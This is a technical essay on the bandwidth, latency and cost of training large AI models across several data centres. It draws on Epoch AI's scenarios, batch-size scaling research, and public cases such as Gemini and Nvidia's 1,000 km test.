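The fit is fairly precise. Most of Bergsma and colleagues' exponents lie between 0.49 and 0.53, though using only their smaller runs gives 0.46. Across a 20,000-fold increase in data, the gap between 0.46 and 0.53 changes the batch size only by a factor of two. They also cite a separate team that got a similar exponent, 0.47, with a different training method. The greater risk is that the trend changes somewhere in the enormous range that nobody has tested publicly.

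Research on a related quantity gives reason for caution. The optimal batch size is the one that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of data, and it is normally smaller than the critical batch size. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, compared four published formulas for it. Extended to 2,000 trillion tokens, they give very different answers:

- Bergsma and colleagues' formula has an exponent of 0.38 and gives about 45 million tokens, if each text sequence is 2,048 tokens long.
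- Schaipp's own formula has an exponent of 0.57 and gives about 305 million.
- Step-Law, which another team fitted to runs that took nearly a million GPU-hours, also has an exponent of 0.57 and gives about 320 million.
- DeepSeek's formula, as Schaipp converted it, has an exponent of 0.69 and gives 2.9 billion.

The largest batch-size estimate is more than 60 times the smallest. Even converting a formula from training compute to data changes the estimate. DeepSeek's original formula related batch size to compute, and it gives about 700 million tokens for a run of 5e28 FLOP.

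Schaipp also found that the usual way of fitting such formulas is sensitive to which runs are included. Fitting one directly to the full set of runs behind Step-Law gave an exponent of 0.58, but leaving out the runs with the most data lowered it to 0.47. Forecasts for much larger runs depend heavily on such differences.

Schaipp estimates that the largest batch that wastes at most 5% of the computing is roughly four times the size of the smallest, so a batch about twice the optimal size should still be acceptable. With his formula, that batch would be about 610 million tokens, and Epoch AI's scenario would need 11 Pbps instead of 5.4.

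Better training methods could allow larger batches. Schaipp cites evidence that Muon, a newer rule for updating the parameters, works with larger batches than AdamW, the standard one. In *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules*, Li, Bu and Xu (2026) used a formula to vary the batch size during training, testing models of up to 7 billion parameters. With the same total computing, their larger varying batches reached the same loss as a constant batch in significantly fewer steps, and therefore with fewer synchronisations. But they expect very large batches to do harm when the amount of data is fixed, because the model gets fewer updates and the random variation in its gradients changes.

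### What happens when the other inputs change

The table below applies the bandwidth formula to Epoch AI's 10 GW scenario and changes one input at a time, except in the last row. All versions allow 24 milliseconds for the signal's travel time, except the one-way ring, which allows 48 because data goes round it twice.

| Change to the scenario | Time left to send data, per step | Bandwidth per link |
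|---|---|---|
| None | 214 ms | 5.4 Pbps |
| One-way ring | 190 ms | 12 Pbps |
| Synchronisation may take 10% of step time | 451 ms | 2.6 Pbps |
| 8-bit gradients | 214 ms | 2.7 Pbps |
| Batch of 550 million tokens | 95 ms | 12 Pbps |
| Batch of 275 million tokens | 35 ms | 33 Pbps |
| Batch of 60 million tokens | none | impossible |
| Larger model, less data | 507 ms | 11 Pbps |
| Exchange overlaps with the backward pass | 3.1 s | 0.37 Pbps |
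| Exchange overlaps with the whole step | 4.7 s | 0.24 Pbps |
| 8-bit gradients and overlap with the backward pass | 3.1 s | 0.18 Pbps |

With 60-million-token batches, close to DeepSeek-V3's largest, a step would last only a quarter of a second. Five per cent of that is 13 milliseconds, less time than the signal takes to go round the ring, so no amount of bandwidth would be enough.

Using 8 bits per parameter instead of 16 halves the traffic but makes each number less accurate. Epoch AI kept 16 bits in this scenario, even though it assumed the chips do most of their arithmetic in 8 bits.

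The row with a larger model follows the common rule that training on about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing. Epoch AI assumed 500 tokens per active parameter, because developers often train smaller models on extra data to make them cheaper to run. At 20 tokens per active parameter, the same 5e28 FLOP would train a model with 360 trillion parameters on 400 trillion tokens. The bandwidth requirement would double, even though each step would take more than twice as long.

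Overlapping the gradient exchange with computation changes the bandwidth estimate most. In Epoch AI's basic calculation, the chips stop computing while the sites exchange gradients, so the links are busy for only about 0.2 seconds of each 5-second step. Epoch AI calls this pessimistic because the exchange can partly overlap with the backward pass, which accounts for about two-thirds of the arithmetic, or 3.2 seconds of each step. If the exchange filled all of that time, 0.37 Pbps would be enough.

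Fully overlapping the gradient exchange with computation is hard because, when the chips process a batch in several smaller passes, the summed gradients are complete only during the last backward pass. With four passes, the last backward pass would take about 0.8 seconds, and the links would need 1.5 Pbps. Sending partial sums earlier would not help, because the sites would have to exchange the whole gradient once for every pass. Overlap also helps little with small batches, since 60-million-token batches would need 4.9 Pbps even if the exchange filled the whole step.

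The plans in the table require between 0.18 and 33 Pbps, a roughly 180-fold range for the same training compute. The lowest figure is slightly less than the capacity of one MAREA cable. Epoch AI's 6 Pbps is therefore a reasonable estimate for a particular plan, but a developer who overlapped the exchange well could manage with much less.

### How the requirement grows with the size of the run

Suppose that developers keep increasing training compute without training for longer, and that they increase parameters and tokens in the same proportion. Suppose also that the critical batch size grows as the square root of the amount of training data. The bandwidth requirement then follows in four steps.

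1. Training compute is proportional to parameters × tokens, so each grows as compute to the power 0.5.
2. The batch size grows as tokens to the power 0.5, which is compute to the power 0.25.
3. The number of steps is tokens divided by batch size, so it grows as compute to the power 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Since the duration is fixed, each step becomes shorter by the same factor.
4. Bandwidth is proportional to parameters divided by step time, so it grows as compute to the power 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75.

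If the batch grows as the data to another power b, the same steps give an exponent of 1 − b/2 for bandwidth. In its 2024 projection of how far training could grow by 2030, Epoch AI speculated that the batch could grow as roughly the cube root of the model's size. A batch exponent of about 0.3 gives a bandwidth exponent of about 0.85.

| Growth of batch size with data (exponent) | Growth of bandwidth with compute (exponent) | Bandwidth for 10 times the compute | Yearly growth if compute grows fivefold a year |
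|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed batch) | 1 | 10 times | 5 times |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 7.1 times | 3.9 times |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 5.6 times | 3.3 times |
| 0.69 | 0.66 | 4.5 times | 2.9 times |

As long as the batch size keeps growing, the bandwidth between sites can grow more slowly than the cluster. At an exponent of 0.75, a run with ten times the compute on ten times as many chips needs 44% less bandwidth between sites per chip. If the price of bandwidth stays the same, the links make up a smaller share of the total cost as runs get larger.

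The absolute bandwidth requirement still rises quickly. Epoch AI found that the bandwidth of the largest network switches had grown 1.4- to 1.6-fold a year. If the requirement grows 3.3-fold a year, operators have to roughly double the number of switches on each link every year, even with the largest switches.

Required bandwidth grows slightly faster than the power law, because steps become shorter while the travel time between sites stays the same. A run ten times the size of Epoch AI's scenario would need about 33 Pbps with a 5% delay, rather than the 30 Pbps calculated from the exponent alone.

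If the extra compute comes from training longer on the same chips, the links need less bandwidth. A run four times as long uses four times the compute to train a model with twice the parameters on twice the tokens. It takes 1.4 times as many steps, so each step lasts 2.8 times as long. Each step sends twice as much data, so the bandwidth needed falls by 29%. The need for more bandwidth therefore comes from adding chips, and Epoch AI expects some of the growth in training compute up to 2030 to come from longer runs.

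### Earlier estimates and why they differ

Epoch AI's 2024 projection estimated that developers could have 4 to 20 Pbps of bandwidth between two data centres by 2030. This was a forecast of what operators could build, not of what a particular run would need. With a single 51.2 Tbps switch, sending the 8-bit gradient of a 16-trillion-parameter model round a one-way ring would take about 5 seconds, which would limit a 300-day run to about 3e28 FLOP. Epoch AI expected much faster links because operators can connect 8 to 32 switches in parallel and each switch might reach 380 to 850 Tbps by the end of the decade.

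The 2025 scenario's 6 Pbps lies within the 2024 projection's range of 4 to 20 Pbps, but that range would support runs of 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP in the 2024 projection, while the 2025 scenario needs 6 Pbps for only 5e28. The two calculations allow very different amounts of time for the exchange. With 4 Pbps and a two-month run, the 2024 formula gives 3e29 FLOP only if synchronisation can take up the whole of every step, with the chips doing all their computing while the data crosses. That figure is therefore an upper limit on what the link could support. The 2025 scenario allows only 5% of the step for synchronisation.

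In *What o3 becomes by 2028*, a LessWrong post from December 2024, Nesov (2024) estimated that a much lower bandwidth, about 300 Tbps, might be enough for a 1 GW training system. He started from Llama 3 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s with about 6 seconds between updates. Its gradients come to about 1.6 terabytes, and he assumed distant sites should exchange them in about a second.

He then scaled this up to 500,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, which have about 80 times the computing power of Meta's cluster. The model would be about nine times larger, with 15 terabytes of gradients. The B200s would work in racks of 72 instead of servers of eight, and he calculated that this would let them finish a batch 2.5 times faster, even with the larger model. The time for the exchange therefore shrinks from one second to 0.4 seconds, and sending 15 terabytes in that time requires 300 Tbps.

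| | 2024 projection, low end | Nesov's estimate | 10 GW scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of run | 3e29 FLOP | 1 GW of chips | 5e28 FLOP, 10 GW of chips |
| Parameters in the gradient | 50 trillion | 3.6 trillion | 72 trillion |
| Bits per parameter | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| Step time | 0.3 s | 2.4 s | 4.8 s |
| Time for synchronisation | the whole step | 0.4 s | 0.25 s |
| Bandwidth | 4 Pbps | 0.3 Pbps | 6 Pbps |

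Epoch AI's 10 GW scenario has ten times the power of Nesov's system but needs twenty times the bandwidth. Its gradient is almost ten times larger, and the links have about half as long to send it. Most of the difference in gradient size comes from the type of model. Nesov scaled up a dense model, while Epoch AI assumed a mixture of experts with 18 times as many parameters as each token uses. A dense model with the same 4 trillion active parameters would need about 330 Tbps in Epoch AI's scenario, little more than Nesov's estimate for a cluster with a tenth of the power.

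## Latency: what distance costs

Laying more fibre along a route adds bandwidth but does not reduce latency, because light in glass takes about 5 microseconds to travel each kilometre.

The table compares this delay with a 4.8-second training step, the step time in Epoch AI's 10 GW scenario. The delay is twice the one-way time for two sites, and the time for one trip round the loop for a two-way ring.

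| Distance | One-way delay | Delay per synchronisation | Share of a 4.8-second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km (within a campus) | 0.005 ms | 0.01 ms | 0.0002% |
| 100 km | 0.5 ms | 1 ms | 0.02% |
| 1,100 km (Atlanta to Wisconsin) | 5.5 ms | 11 ms | 0.2% |
| 4,800 km ring of 23 sites | 24 ms for the whole loop | 24 ms | 0.5% |

These delays are trivial as long as the sites synchronise once per step and each step lasts several seconds.

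Network equipment adds a little more delay. Epoch AI allows 28 microseconds at each site for switches to convert light into electrical signals and back, the time light takes to travel 5.6 km of fibre. The total is 0.6 milliseconds for 23 sites. For 1,000 small sites it would be 28 milliseconds, more than light takes to travel the 4,800 km of fibre.

Hollow-core fibre is the only product that shortens the propagation delay. Its light travels through a hollow channel instead of solid glass, at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, which cuts the delay by a third to about 3.3 microseconds per kilometre. No signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, so later products could reduce the delay little further. High-frequency traders already use hollow-core fibre. On the 4,800 km ring it would save 8 milliseconds per step, or less than 0.2% of the step time, and Epoch AI considers ordinary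 fibre fast enough for its scenario.

### The largest run that distance would allow

In its 2024 projection, Epoch AI calculated how large a training run could become if latency between sites were the only obstacle.

1. An 11,000 km loop of fibre connects all the main data-centre hubs in the United States. This is a deliberately high estimate of the distance. Light takes 55 milliseconds to go round.
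2. In a one-way ring the data goes round twice, so each synchronisation takes at least 110 milliseconds.
3. A run of 300 days lasts 26 million seconds, which leaves room for at most 240 million updates.
4. Each update uses a batch of 60 million tokens, the size that GPT-4 is rumoured to have reached. The whole run then processes about 14 quadrillion tokens.
5. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 700 trillion parameters. Training it takes 6 × 700 trillion × 14 quadrillion, or about 6e31 FLOP.

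This is roughly 120,000 times the training compute of Grok 4 and 300 times what Epoch AI expected the largest run of 2030 to use. Epoch AI concluded that latency was unlikely to be the binding limit.

The batch size is the most important assumption. In this calculation the number of parameters rises with the number of tokens, so training compute grows with the square of the batch size. The loop length and the duration are also squared, but their values are uncertain by no more than a factor of two or three. The batch-size formulas that Schaipp compared differ by a factor of more than 60, which would change the result by a factor of more than 3,600.

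The table shows what happens when the inputs change.

| Change to the calculation | Largest run |
|---|---|
| None | 6e31 FLOP |
| Batch of 4 million tokens | 3e29 FLOP |
| Batch of 1.1 billion tokens | 2e34 FLOP |
| Two-way ring (55 ms per synchronisation) | 2e32 FLOP |
| 500 tokens per parameter instead of 20 | 2e30 FLOP |
| Delay takes at most 5% of each step | 1.5e29 FLOP |
| Delay takes at most 5%, batch of 1.1 billion tokens | 5e31 FLOP |

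The original calculation fills every step with travel time, leaving the chips no time to compute. The 5% rows instead limit travel to 5% of each step. Each step must then last at least 2.2 seconds, and the largest possible run shrinks 400-fold, to slightly less than the 2e29 FLOP projected for 2030. With 60-million-token batches, an 11,000 km loop would therefore constrain training within a few years. Epoch AI's later estimate of the critical batch size, 1.1 billion tokens, removes that constraint.

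### A simulation of two sites

Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable result in *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap*. They work for Corning, which makes optical fibre and so has an interest in the answer. They simulated two data centres training GPT-3-sized models, with 13 or 175 billion parameters, on up to 8,192 GPUs. The centres were 0.3 to 1,000 km apart, connected by an 800 Gbps link over either ordinary or hollow-core fibre. Each centre held complete replicas of the model, and the two exchanged gradients layer by layer during the backward pass.

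Papavasileiou and colleagues measured the share of each training step that the chips spent computing. Below 10 km, this share was close to 100% with or without hollow-core fibre, because nearly all of the delay overlapped with the backward pass. It fell steadily at longer distances. Hollow-core fibre helped most between 10 and 100 km, where it raised the share by up to 25%, and they recommend that range for linked sites.

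Training the larger model on H100 chips took about 26 times as long at 1,000 km as at 0.3 km over ordinary fibre, and about 17 times as long over hollow-core fibre. On the older A100 chips, the same increase in distance made training take about four times as long over ordinary fibre. Faster chips finish each layer sooner, so less of each data exchange can overlap with computation. The larger model slowed down less than the smaller one because each of its layers takes longer to compute.

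A one-way delay of 5 milliseconds does not easily explain a 26-fold slowdown. The slowdown is probably so large because the simulation synchronises layer by layer. An exchange over 1,000 km takes at least 10 milliseconds for the round trip. If the exchanges for 100 layers wait for one another, the delays add up to a second per step, compared with about 10 milliseconds if the network sends the same gradients back to back. Papavasileiou and colleagues leave grouping gradients from several layers to future work. They also assume that the chips compute at peak speed. Real clusters reach roughly half of that, so their computation takes about twice as long and more of the exchange can happen while the chips compute.

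The multiples also look doubtful. Papavasileiou and colleagues say that the H100 cluster still completes each step sooner than the A100 cluster. If the H100 cluster slows by a factor of 26 at 1,000 km and the A100 cluster by a factor of 4, the H100 cluster would have to be at least 6.5 times faster at 0.3 km, but the chips they modelled differ in speed by a factor of 3.2. They do not report the batch size or the step time, which would help to resolve the discrepancy.

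To test whether bandwidth or latency was to blame, they doubled the link to 1.6 Tbps and gained at most 0.66%. They tried this only with 256 GPUs, and a larger cluster would finish computing the same batch sooner, so less of the transfer could overlap with computation. The 10 km threshold is best read as the distance at which latency starts to slow a run that synchronises one layer at a time. Gherghescu and colleagues calculated that the backward pass could hide a 30-millisecond delay in a run split between the two US coasts, so a better schedule could raise the threshold far beyond 10 km.

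### The latency wall inside one site

Latency limits training even when every chip is at one site. The layers run in order, so a training step takes at least as long as one forward and backward pass through all of them, with every operation and every exchange between chips running as fast as the hardware allows. Epoch AI calls this limit the latency wall.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, timed smaller and smaller matrix multiplications on an A100 chip. Below a certain size the time stopped falling and stayed at about 4.5 microseconds, which is the overhead of starting and finishing any operation. Exchanges between chips add several microseconds more, and the researchers assumed 9 microseconds for the two together. They simplified each layer to two multiplications, which run once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass:

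minimum step time = 4 × number of layers × latency per operation.

Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives the example of a 120-layer model, for which each training step takes at least 4 × 120 × 9 microseconds, or 4.3 milliseconds. A three-month run could fit about 1.8 billion such steps. With batches of 4 million tokens, as in GPT-3's training, it would process 7.2 quadrillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, this limits the model to nearly 400 trillion parameters and the training compute to about 2e31 FLOP.

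When latency limits a cluster's training speed, adding chips does not make training faster. Eight times as many chips run at an eighth of the utilisation, so they do no extra work. When a cluster is short of bandwidth, more chips still help, though inefficiently. In one of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's cases, utilisation falls with the cube root of the number of chips, so eight times as many chips run at half the utilisation and do four times the work.

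A larger cluster can raise the minimum step time. In its 2024 projection, Epoch AI counted four multiplications per layer and estimated a minimum of 110 microseconds per layer in each step when GPUs exchange data only within one eight-GPU server. If each exchange involves 16 servers, the messages pass through several levels of switches, and the minimum rises to about 400 microseconds. Direct connections between all the servers would avoid most of this increase but make the network more complicated.

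Distance adds delay to every exchange between chips. If chips share every layer, the 120-layer model needs 480 exchanges per step. One kilometre of fibre in each exchange would add 2.4 milliseconds per step, more than half the minimum step time. A hundred kilometres would add a quarter of a second, and the distance from Atlanta to Wisconsin would add 2.6 seconds. Chips can still exchange gradients across a continent, because they do so only once per step.

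#### Model shape and batch size

In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, the compute of the largest possible training run grows with the square of the ratio of batch size to number of layers. Doubling the batch or halving the layers therefore allows four times the training compute. Cutting the latency to a tenth, or 0.9 microseconds, would allow a hundred times as much, but they doubt that hardware could go further, because that is only several times as long as a chip takes to read its own memory.

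Developers have tended to add layers as models grow, and across one large set of published models the number of layers rose as the number of parameters to the power 0.27. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect the critical batch size to rise as roughly the cube root of the parameters, so the two trends nearly cancel and the latency limit stays about where it is. A wider, shallower model would relax the limit, but there is little published research on how much worse such a model would perform. Epoch AI cites experiments that removed up to half of the middle layers from trained models with only a small loss in performance. This suggests that shallower models might perform well, but removing layers after training is different from training without them.

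The trend in layers implies about 900 layers for a model with 700 trillion parameters. At the 120 microseconds per layer that Epoch AI assumed, one pass through them and back would take 107 milliseconds, almost the same as two trips round the 11,000 km loop. So at the scale where distance would limit a run, the model's depth would limit it about as much, even at a single site.

Epoch AI estimated that, with 2024 servers, limits on memory and network bandwidth would start to lower utilisation well before the latency limit, at about 2e28 FLOP, or 40 times the training compute of Grok 4. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest runs would reach that point a little over two years after Grok 4 and the latency limit after about six and a half. Larger batches push back both limits. When Epoch AI assumed that batch size grows as the amount of data to the power 0.47, close to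 what Bergsma and colleagues later measured, utilisation began to fall only at around 3e30 FLOP.

### Variable delays, lost data and broken links

All of these calculations treat the delay as constant. Software can plan around a constant delay by starting each exchange early enough. Real networks also have delays that vary from moment to moment, mostly because packets (the small pieces into which networks divide data) queue at busy switches. Papavasileiou and colleagues assumed a dedicated link without congestion, and *MLSYSIM* (2026), a tool for modelling AI clusters, uses fixed network speeds that don't account for changing congestion.

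Variable delays slow training more than constant delays with the same average, because one slow link holds up an all-reduce just as one slow server does. If each of the 23 links in Epoch AI's ring were unusually slow in one step out of a hundred, independently of the others, about a fifth of all steps would have at least one slow link.

A lasting fault on one link slows every step by the same amount. Each link in the ring carries the whole gradient, so the other links cannot make up for a weak one. If one link in the 10 GW scenario dropped to half its capacity, sending the gradient would take 380 milliseconds instead of 190, and the whole synchronisation would take about 400. The chips at all 23 sites would lose about 8% of each step, even with the other 22 links at full capacity.

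Lost data should matter less. Epoch AI assumes that at most one bit in 1e15 arrives wrong, or about one error per synchronisation, and that the network resends only the damaged packet, which takes about 1 millisecond. That error count covers one direction of one link, and both directions of all 23 links would produce about 50 errors. Even if each repair delayed the whole exchange, one after another, which is unlikely, the sites would lose 50 milliseconds, or 1% of a step. The estimate depends on clean fibre and on resending only what is missing. At 6 Pbps, a 200 km link has about 6 terabits in transit at any moment, so a protocol that resent everything after an error could waste a lot of capacity.

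Linking sites adds points of failure, which Epoch AI lists among the disadvantages, and a cable can be cut. A two-way ring can in principle survive one cut. The sites then form a chain, and partial sums can run from both ends to the middle while the totals run back. Each link still carries one full gradient in each direction, so the exchange takes about as long as before once the software has rerouted it. A second cut splits the sites into two groups, and neither can compute the full sum.

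Training then stops everywhere, because the usual method needs identical chips in "near-perfect synchronization" (Douillard, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*). *Decoupled DiLoCo* presents a method, developed at Google DeepMind, that is meant to keep a run going when some of its hardware fails.

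## Long-distance links: what has been built and which models were trained across them

A dedicated link is optical fibre that one operator reserves for traffic between its own sites. The public internet is far too slow for distant sites to synchronise a large model at every training step. Epoch AI calculates that in one second, a 10 Gbps business connection could send the gradient of a model with only about 560 million parameters.

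### What a link consists of

Operators use optical fibres in pairs, one for each direction. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) describes the equipment that turns a pair into a link. All three work for SemiAnalysis, which sells research on chips and data centres.

1. A switch at each site gathers traffic from the racks.
2. A transceiver in each switch port converts electrical signals into light, and a matching one at the far end converts them back.
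3. A multiplexer combines the light from many transceivers on one strand. Each transceiver uses a slightly different wavelength, or colour, so the signals stay separate.
4. Amplifiers every 60 to 100 km restore the strength of the light. On routes of thousands of kilometres, the operator may also have to convert the signal to electricity, clean it up and send it again.

A fibre pair's capacity is the number of wavelengths multiplied by the data rate of each. With 64 wavelengths at 800 Gbps, a pair carries 51.2 Tbps in each direction. Patel and colleagues put typical installations at 20 to 60 Tbps per pair.

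Inside a building, transceivers usually send light at four levels of brightness, which gives 2 bits per pulse. Coherent transceivers, which are used over long distances, also vary the phase and polarisation of the light and can fit 8 bits into each pulse. They need a tunable laser, which Patel and colleagues describe as very expensive. Some coherent transceivers plug directly into an ordinary data-centre switch and reach 120 to 500 km.

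Digging the trench and getting permission for it cost much more than the fibre. Patel and colleagues estimate that laying 1,000 fibre pairs between Phoenix and Dallas would cost only slightly more than laying 200. Builders therefore lay more strands than they need and can rent out the unused ones, known as dark fibre. An operator can also light a few wavelengths on each pair at first and add others later without digging again.

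Companies report the size of their fibre networks in route-miles, the length of the path, and fibre-miles, that length multiplied by the number of strands. A 100-mile cable with 288 strands is 100 route-miles but 28,800 fibre-miles. The American fibre company Zayo has 224,000 route-miles and 32 million fibre-miles in North America, according to Casper (2026), in *Zayo, Nvidia Team Up to Expand Fiber for AI Traffic*. That is an average of about 143 strands along each route.

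Equipment makers call this kind of network "scale-across", to distinguish it from "scale-up" networks, which connect the chips within a rack, and "scale-out" networks, which connect racks into a cluster. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, added the term "scale-across" in August 2025, when he introduced networking equipment for linking data centres "across cities, nations and continents", according to insideHPC's *The AI Superfactory* (2025).

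The term "scale-across" doesn't refer to a fixed distance. Kannan Raj, who designs AI infrastructure at Oracle, told an optical-networking conference that it could mean anything from 10 km to thousands of kilometres, according to RCR Wireless News. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* also uses it for links between buildings, so a scale-across cluster may occupy a single site.

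### What a 6 Pbps network would cost

Epoch AI estimated the cost of the network in its 10 GW scenario, a 4,800 km ring that connects 23 sites at 6 Pbps in each direction. Each link would need about 120 fibre pairs at 51.2 Tbps per pair.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Underground installation | 4,800 km × $53,314 | $256 million |
| Fibre and casing | 4,800 km × about $6,700 | $32 million |
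| Switches | 23 sites × 236 switches × $21,599 | $117 million |

Epoch AI rounds the first two items to $290 million and the switches to $120 million, for a total of $410 million. It estimates that building the data centres would cost $90 billion and the computing racks another $150 billion. The network would thus add less than half a per cent to the construction cost.

The largest omission is the transceivers. A capacity of 6 Pbps takes 7,500 wavelengths at 800 Gbps, and each wavelength needs a transceiver at both ends, so each link needs 15,000 transceivers and the ring needs 345,000. Every $1,000 in the price of a transceiver adds $345 million, and a price above about $1,400 would push the network's cost past 1% of construction costs.

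Epoch AI left out amplifiers too, but estimated that they would add only $500 to $1,000 per kilometre, or at most $4.8 million. This looks too low for the whole cable. An amplifier normally serves a single strand, so 240 strands would need at least 11,500 amplifiers at the spacing Patel and colleagues give, and $4.8 million would leave about $400 for each. If Epoch AI's figure is for one pair, amplifiers for all 120 pairs would cost $290 million to $580 million.

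The switch count covers only the ports that face other sites. The ports that face the racks would need about the same number of additional switches, which would cost another $120 million.

If each transceiver cost $10,000 and the amplifiers cost the top of that range, the network would cost about $4.6 billion, eleven times Epoch AI's figure. That is 5% of the construction cost, or just under 2% of construction and racks together. Epoch AI's claim of less than 1% is probably wrong, but its conclusion that the links are cheap compared with the data centres still holds.

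Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. Epoch AI expects getting construction permits in several states to be complicated, and Patel and colleagues warn that regulation and construction schedules slow the building of any new fibre. As a rough guide to the possible pace, Zayo's projects covered more than 15,000 route-miles in 18 months, five times the length of Epoch AI's ring. But that total includes extra cable on existing routes, which is probably quicker to install than new routes.

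Transceiver supply could also cause delays. Patel and colleagues name four major global suppliers of long-distance equipment and four companies that make its main components. It is unclear how quickly they could fill an order for 345,000 transceivers.

A developer can avoid much of this by reducing the bandwidth the run needs. If the gradient exchange overlaps fully with the backward pass, the same run needs about 0.37 Pbps, which eight fibre pairs per link and about 21,000 transceivers could carry. Digging a new trench would cost the same, but a developer who needs only eight pairs has a better chance of finding dark fibre to rent.

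Microsoft alone has signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres, according to Dylan Patel, quoted in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. That is much more than Epoch AI's estimate for one ring, but the deals presumably cover many routes and uses besides training.

### Models trained in more than one data centre

Google has made the clearest public statements. *Gemini* (2023) reports that the company trained Gemini 1.0 Ultra on a large fleet of its own chips, called TPUs, "across multiple datacenters". The chips formed groups of 4,096, each holding complete replicas of the model, and the groups exchanged gradients at every step. Software scheduled these exchanges to overlap with computation as much as possible.

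For Gemini 2.5, Google used the same approach with groups of 8,960 newer chips. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the groups as "distributed across multiple datacenters". Google did not give the distances between the data centres for either model.

A data centre is often a single building, so "multiple datacenters" may all be at one site. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini 2.5 needed between 2 and 20 groups of chips, drawing 20 to 200 megawatts. It suspects that they were in two to four buildings close together, perhaps all on Google's campus in New Albany, Ohio, which would mean the model trained at one site.

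The groups could also have been farther apart. Patel and colleagues describe three Google sites around Council Bluffs, Iowa, and Omaha, Nebraska, about 15 miles from one another, and a fourth about 50 miles away in Lincoln. They report that Google's software can already train one model synchronously across several campuses in a region. Even 50 miles of fibre adds only 0.4 milliseconds in each direction, so neither Gemini run is evidence that synchronous training works across a continent.

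Google published one measure of efficiency, goodput. It was 97% for Gemini 1.0, meaning that the chips spent that share of the run's total time computing useful new steps. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, compare this with 93% for Gemini 2.5 and call the two measures similar.

The real gap was probably wider, because the figure for Gemini 2.5 is the share of time that the chips spent computing anything, including the roughly 4.5% of steps that were repeats or work that the engineers later discarded. Without those steps, goodput by the earlier definition would be about 89%.

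Neither percentage measures how much distance slows training. Google attributes all of the remaining 6.6% for Gemini 2.5 to hardware failures. About half was spent reorganising the run after a failure, and half on rare cases where automatic recovery did not work. If chips also waited for gradients from another building, that waiting must be included in the 93.4% that Google counts as computing.

OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, on more than one cluster. Its announcement, *Introducing GPT-4.5*, mentions only "Microsoft Azure AI supercomputers". In a recorded conversation transcribed on the web page *GPT 4.5*, Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, said that OpenAI needed more computing power than before and that it "was not available as part of one cluster". He did not say in that passage whether the clusters were on the same campus or in different states.

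Tootoonchian also said that another tenfold increase in scale would require better fault tolerance, because the existing system was at the limit of what his team could keep running.

The newest case is Meta's Prometheus cluster in New Albany. According to Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus*, the cluster spans several buildings, and Meta trained its new Muse models on the first stage.

In September 2024, Patel and colleagues predicted that Google would be able to carry out gigawatt-scale training runs across several campuses in 2025, and reported that OpenAI and Microsoft planned giant runs across the whole United States. Both kinds of run may have happened without an announcement, but no developer appears to have named a frontier model that it trained across sites hundreds of kilometres apart.

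### Nvidia's test over 1,000 km

The best public evidence for longer distances is Nvidia's 2025 test with Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters. Nvidia trained the model on 3,072 GPUs in one data centre, then on the same number split equally between two data centres about 1,000 km apart. The split system processed text at more than 96% of the single-site speed.

One reason is that Nvidia's software sends as little as possible over the long link. Nvidia describes a three-stage all-reduce that its training software uses. Here is an example with two sites, two replicas at each site and a gradient of two numbers:

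| | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Site A, replica 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Site A, replica 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Site B, replica 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Site B, replica 4 | 7 | 8 |

1. Each site adds up its own gradients over its fast local network and divides the work among its replicas. Replica 1 gets the total for the first number at site A (4), and replica 2 gets the total for the second (6). At site B, replicas 3 and 4 get 12 and 14.
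2. The sites combine their totals over the long link. Replicas 1 and 3 arrive at 16, and replicas 2 and 4 at 20.
3. The replicas at each site share the results locally, so that all four have 16 and 20.

Each site sends only two numbers over the long link, the size of one gradient, and would send the same amount if it had a thousand replicas.

The software also overlaps the exchange between sites with the traffic inside them. This probably explains why Nvidia lost less than 4% at 1,000 km, while Corning's simulation, which exchanged gradients one layer at a time, showed a slowdown of up to 26-fold at the same distance. Nvidia's result shows that a slowdown that large is avoidable.

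However, the test was much easier than a frontier run. Training a large model on few chips makes each step slow, which leaves plenty of time to send the gradient over the link. Suppose Nvidia used H100s at 40% utilisation and batches of 4 million tokens.

| | 3,072 GPUs | 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Step time | 6.6 s | 0.2 s |
| Bandwidth needed, if the exchange fills the backward pass | 1.2 Tbps | 40 Tbps |
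| Share of the step taken by a 10 ms round trip | 0.15% | 5% |

A developer with 100,000 GPUs would use a larger model and larger batches, which would make the steps longer again. But Nvidia, which sells the chips and networks, measured the 96% itself on a cluster about a thirtieth of that size.

Google's test of DiLoCo across four regions avoided the problem in a different way, by synchronising less often.

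### Networks without a named training run

Several companies have built or announced links that could support larger runs, without saying which models they have trained on them.

Microsoft has built the most ambitious long-distance link. Its Fairwater data centre in Atlanta opened in October 2025, and a dedicated network connects it to the first Fairwater site, in Wisconsin. Each site can hold hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains that the company chose distant sites for their available land and power. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, said there that developers would have to train across multiple regions, but that "nobody's really run into that problem yet". If he was right, no training run before late 2025 had needed more than one region.

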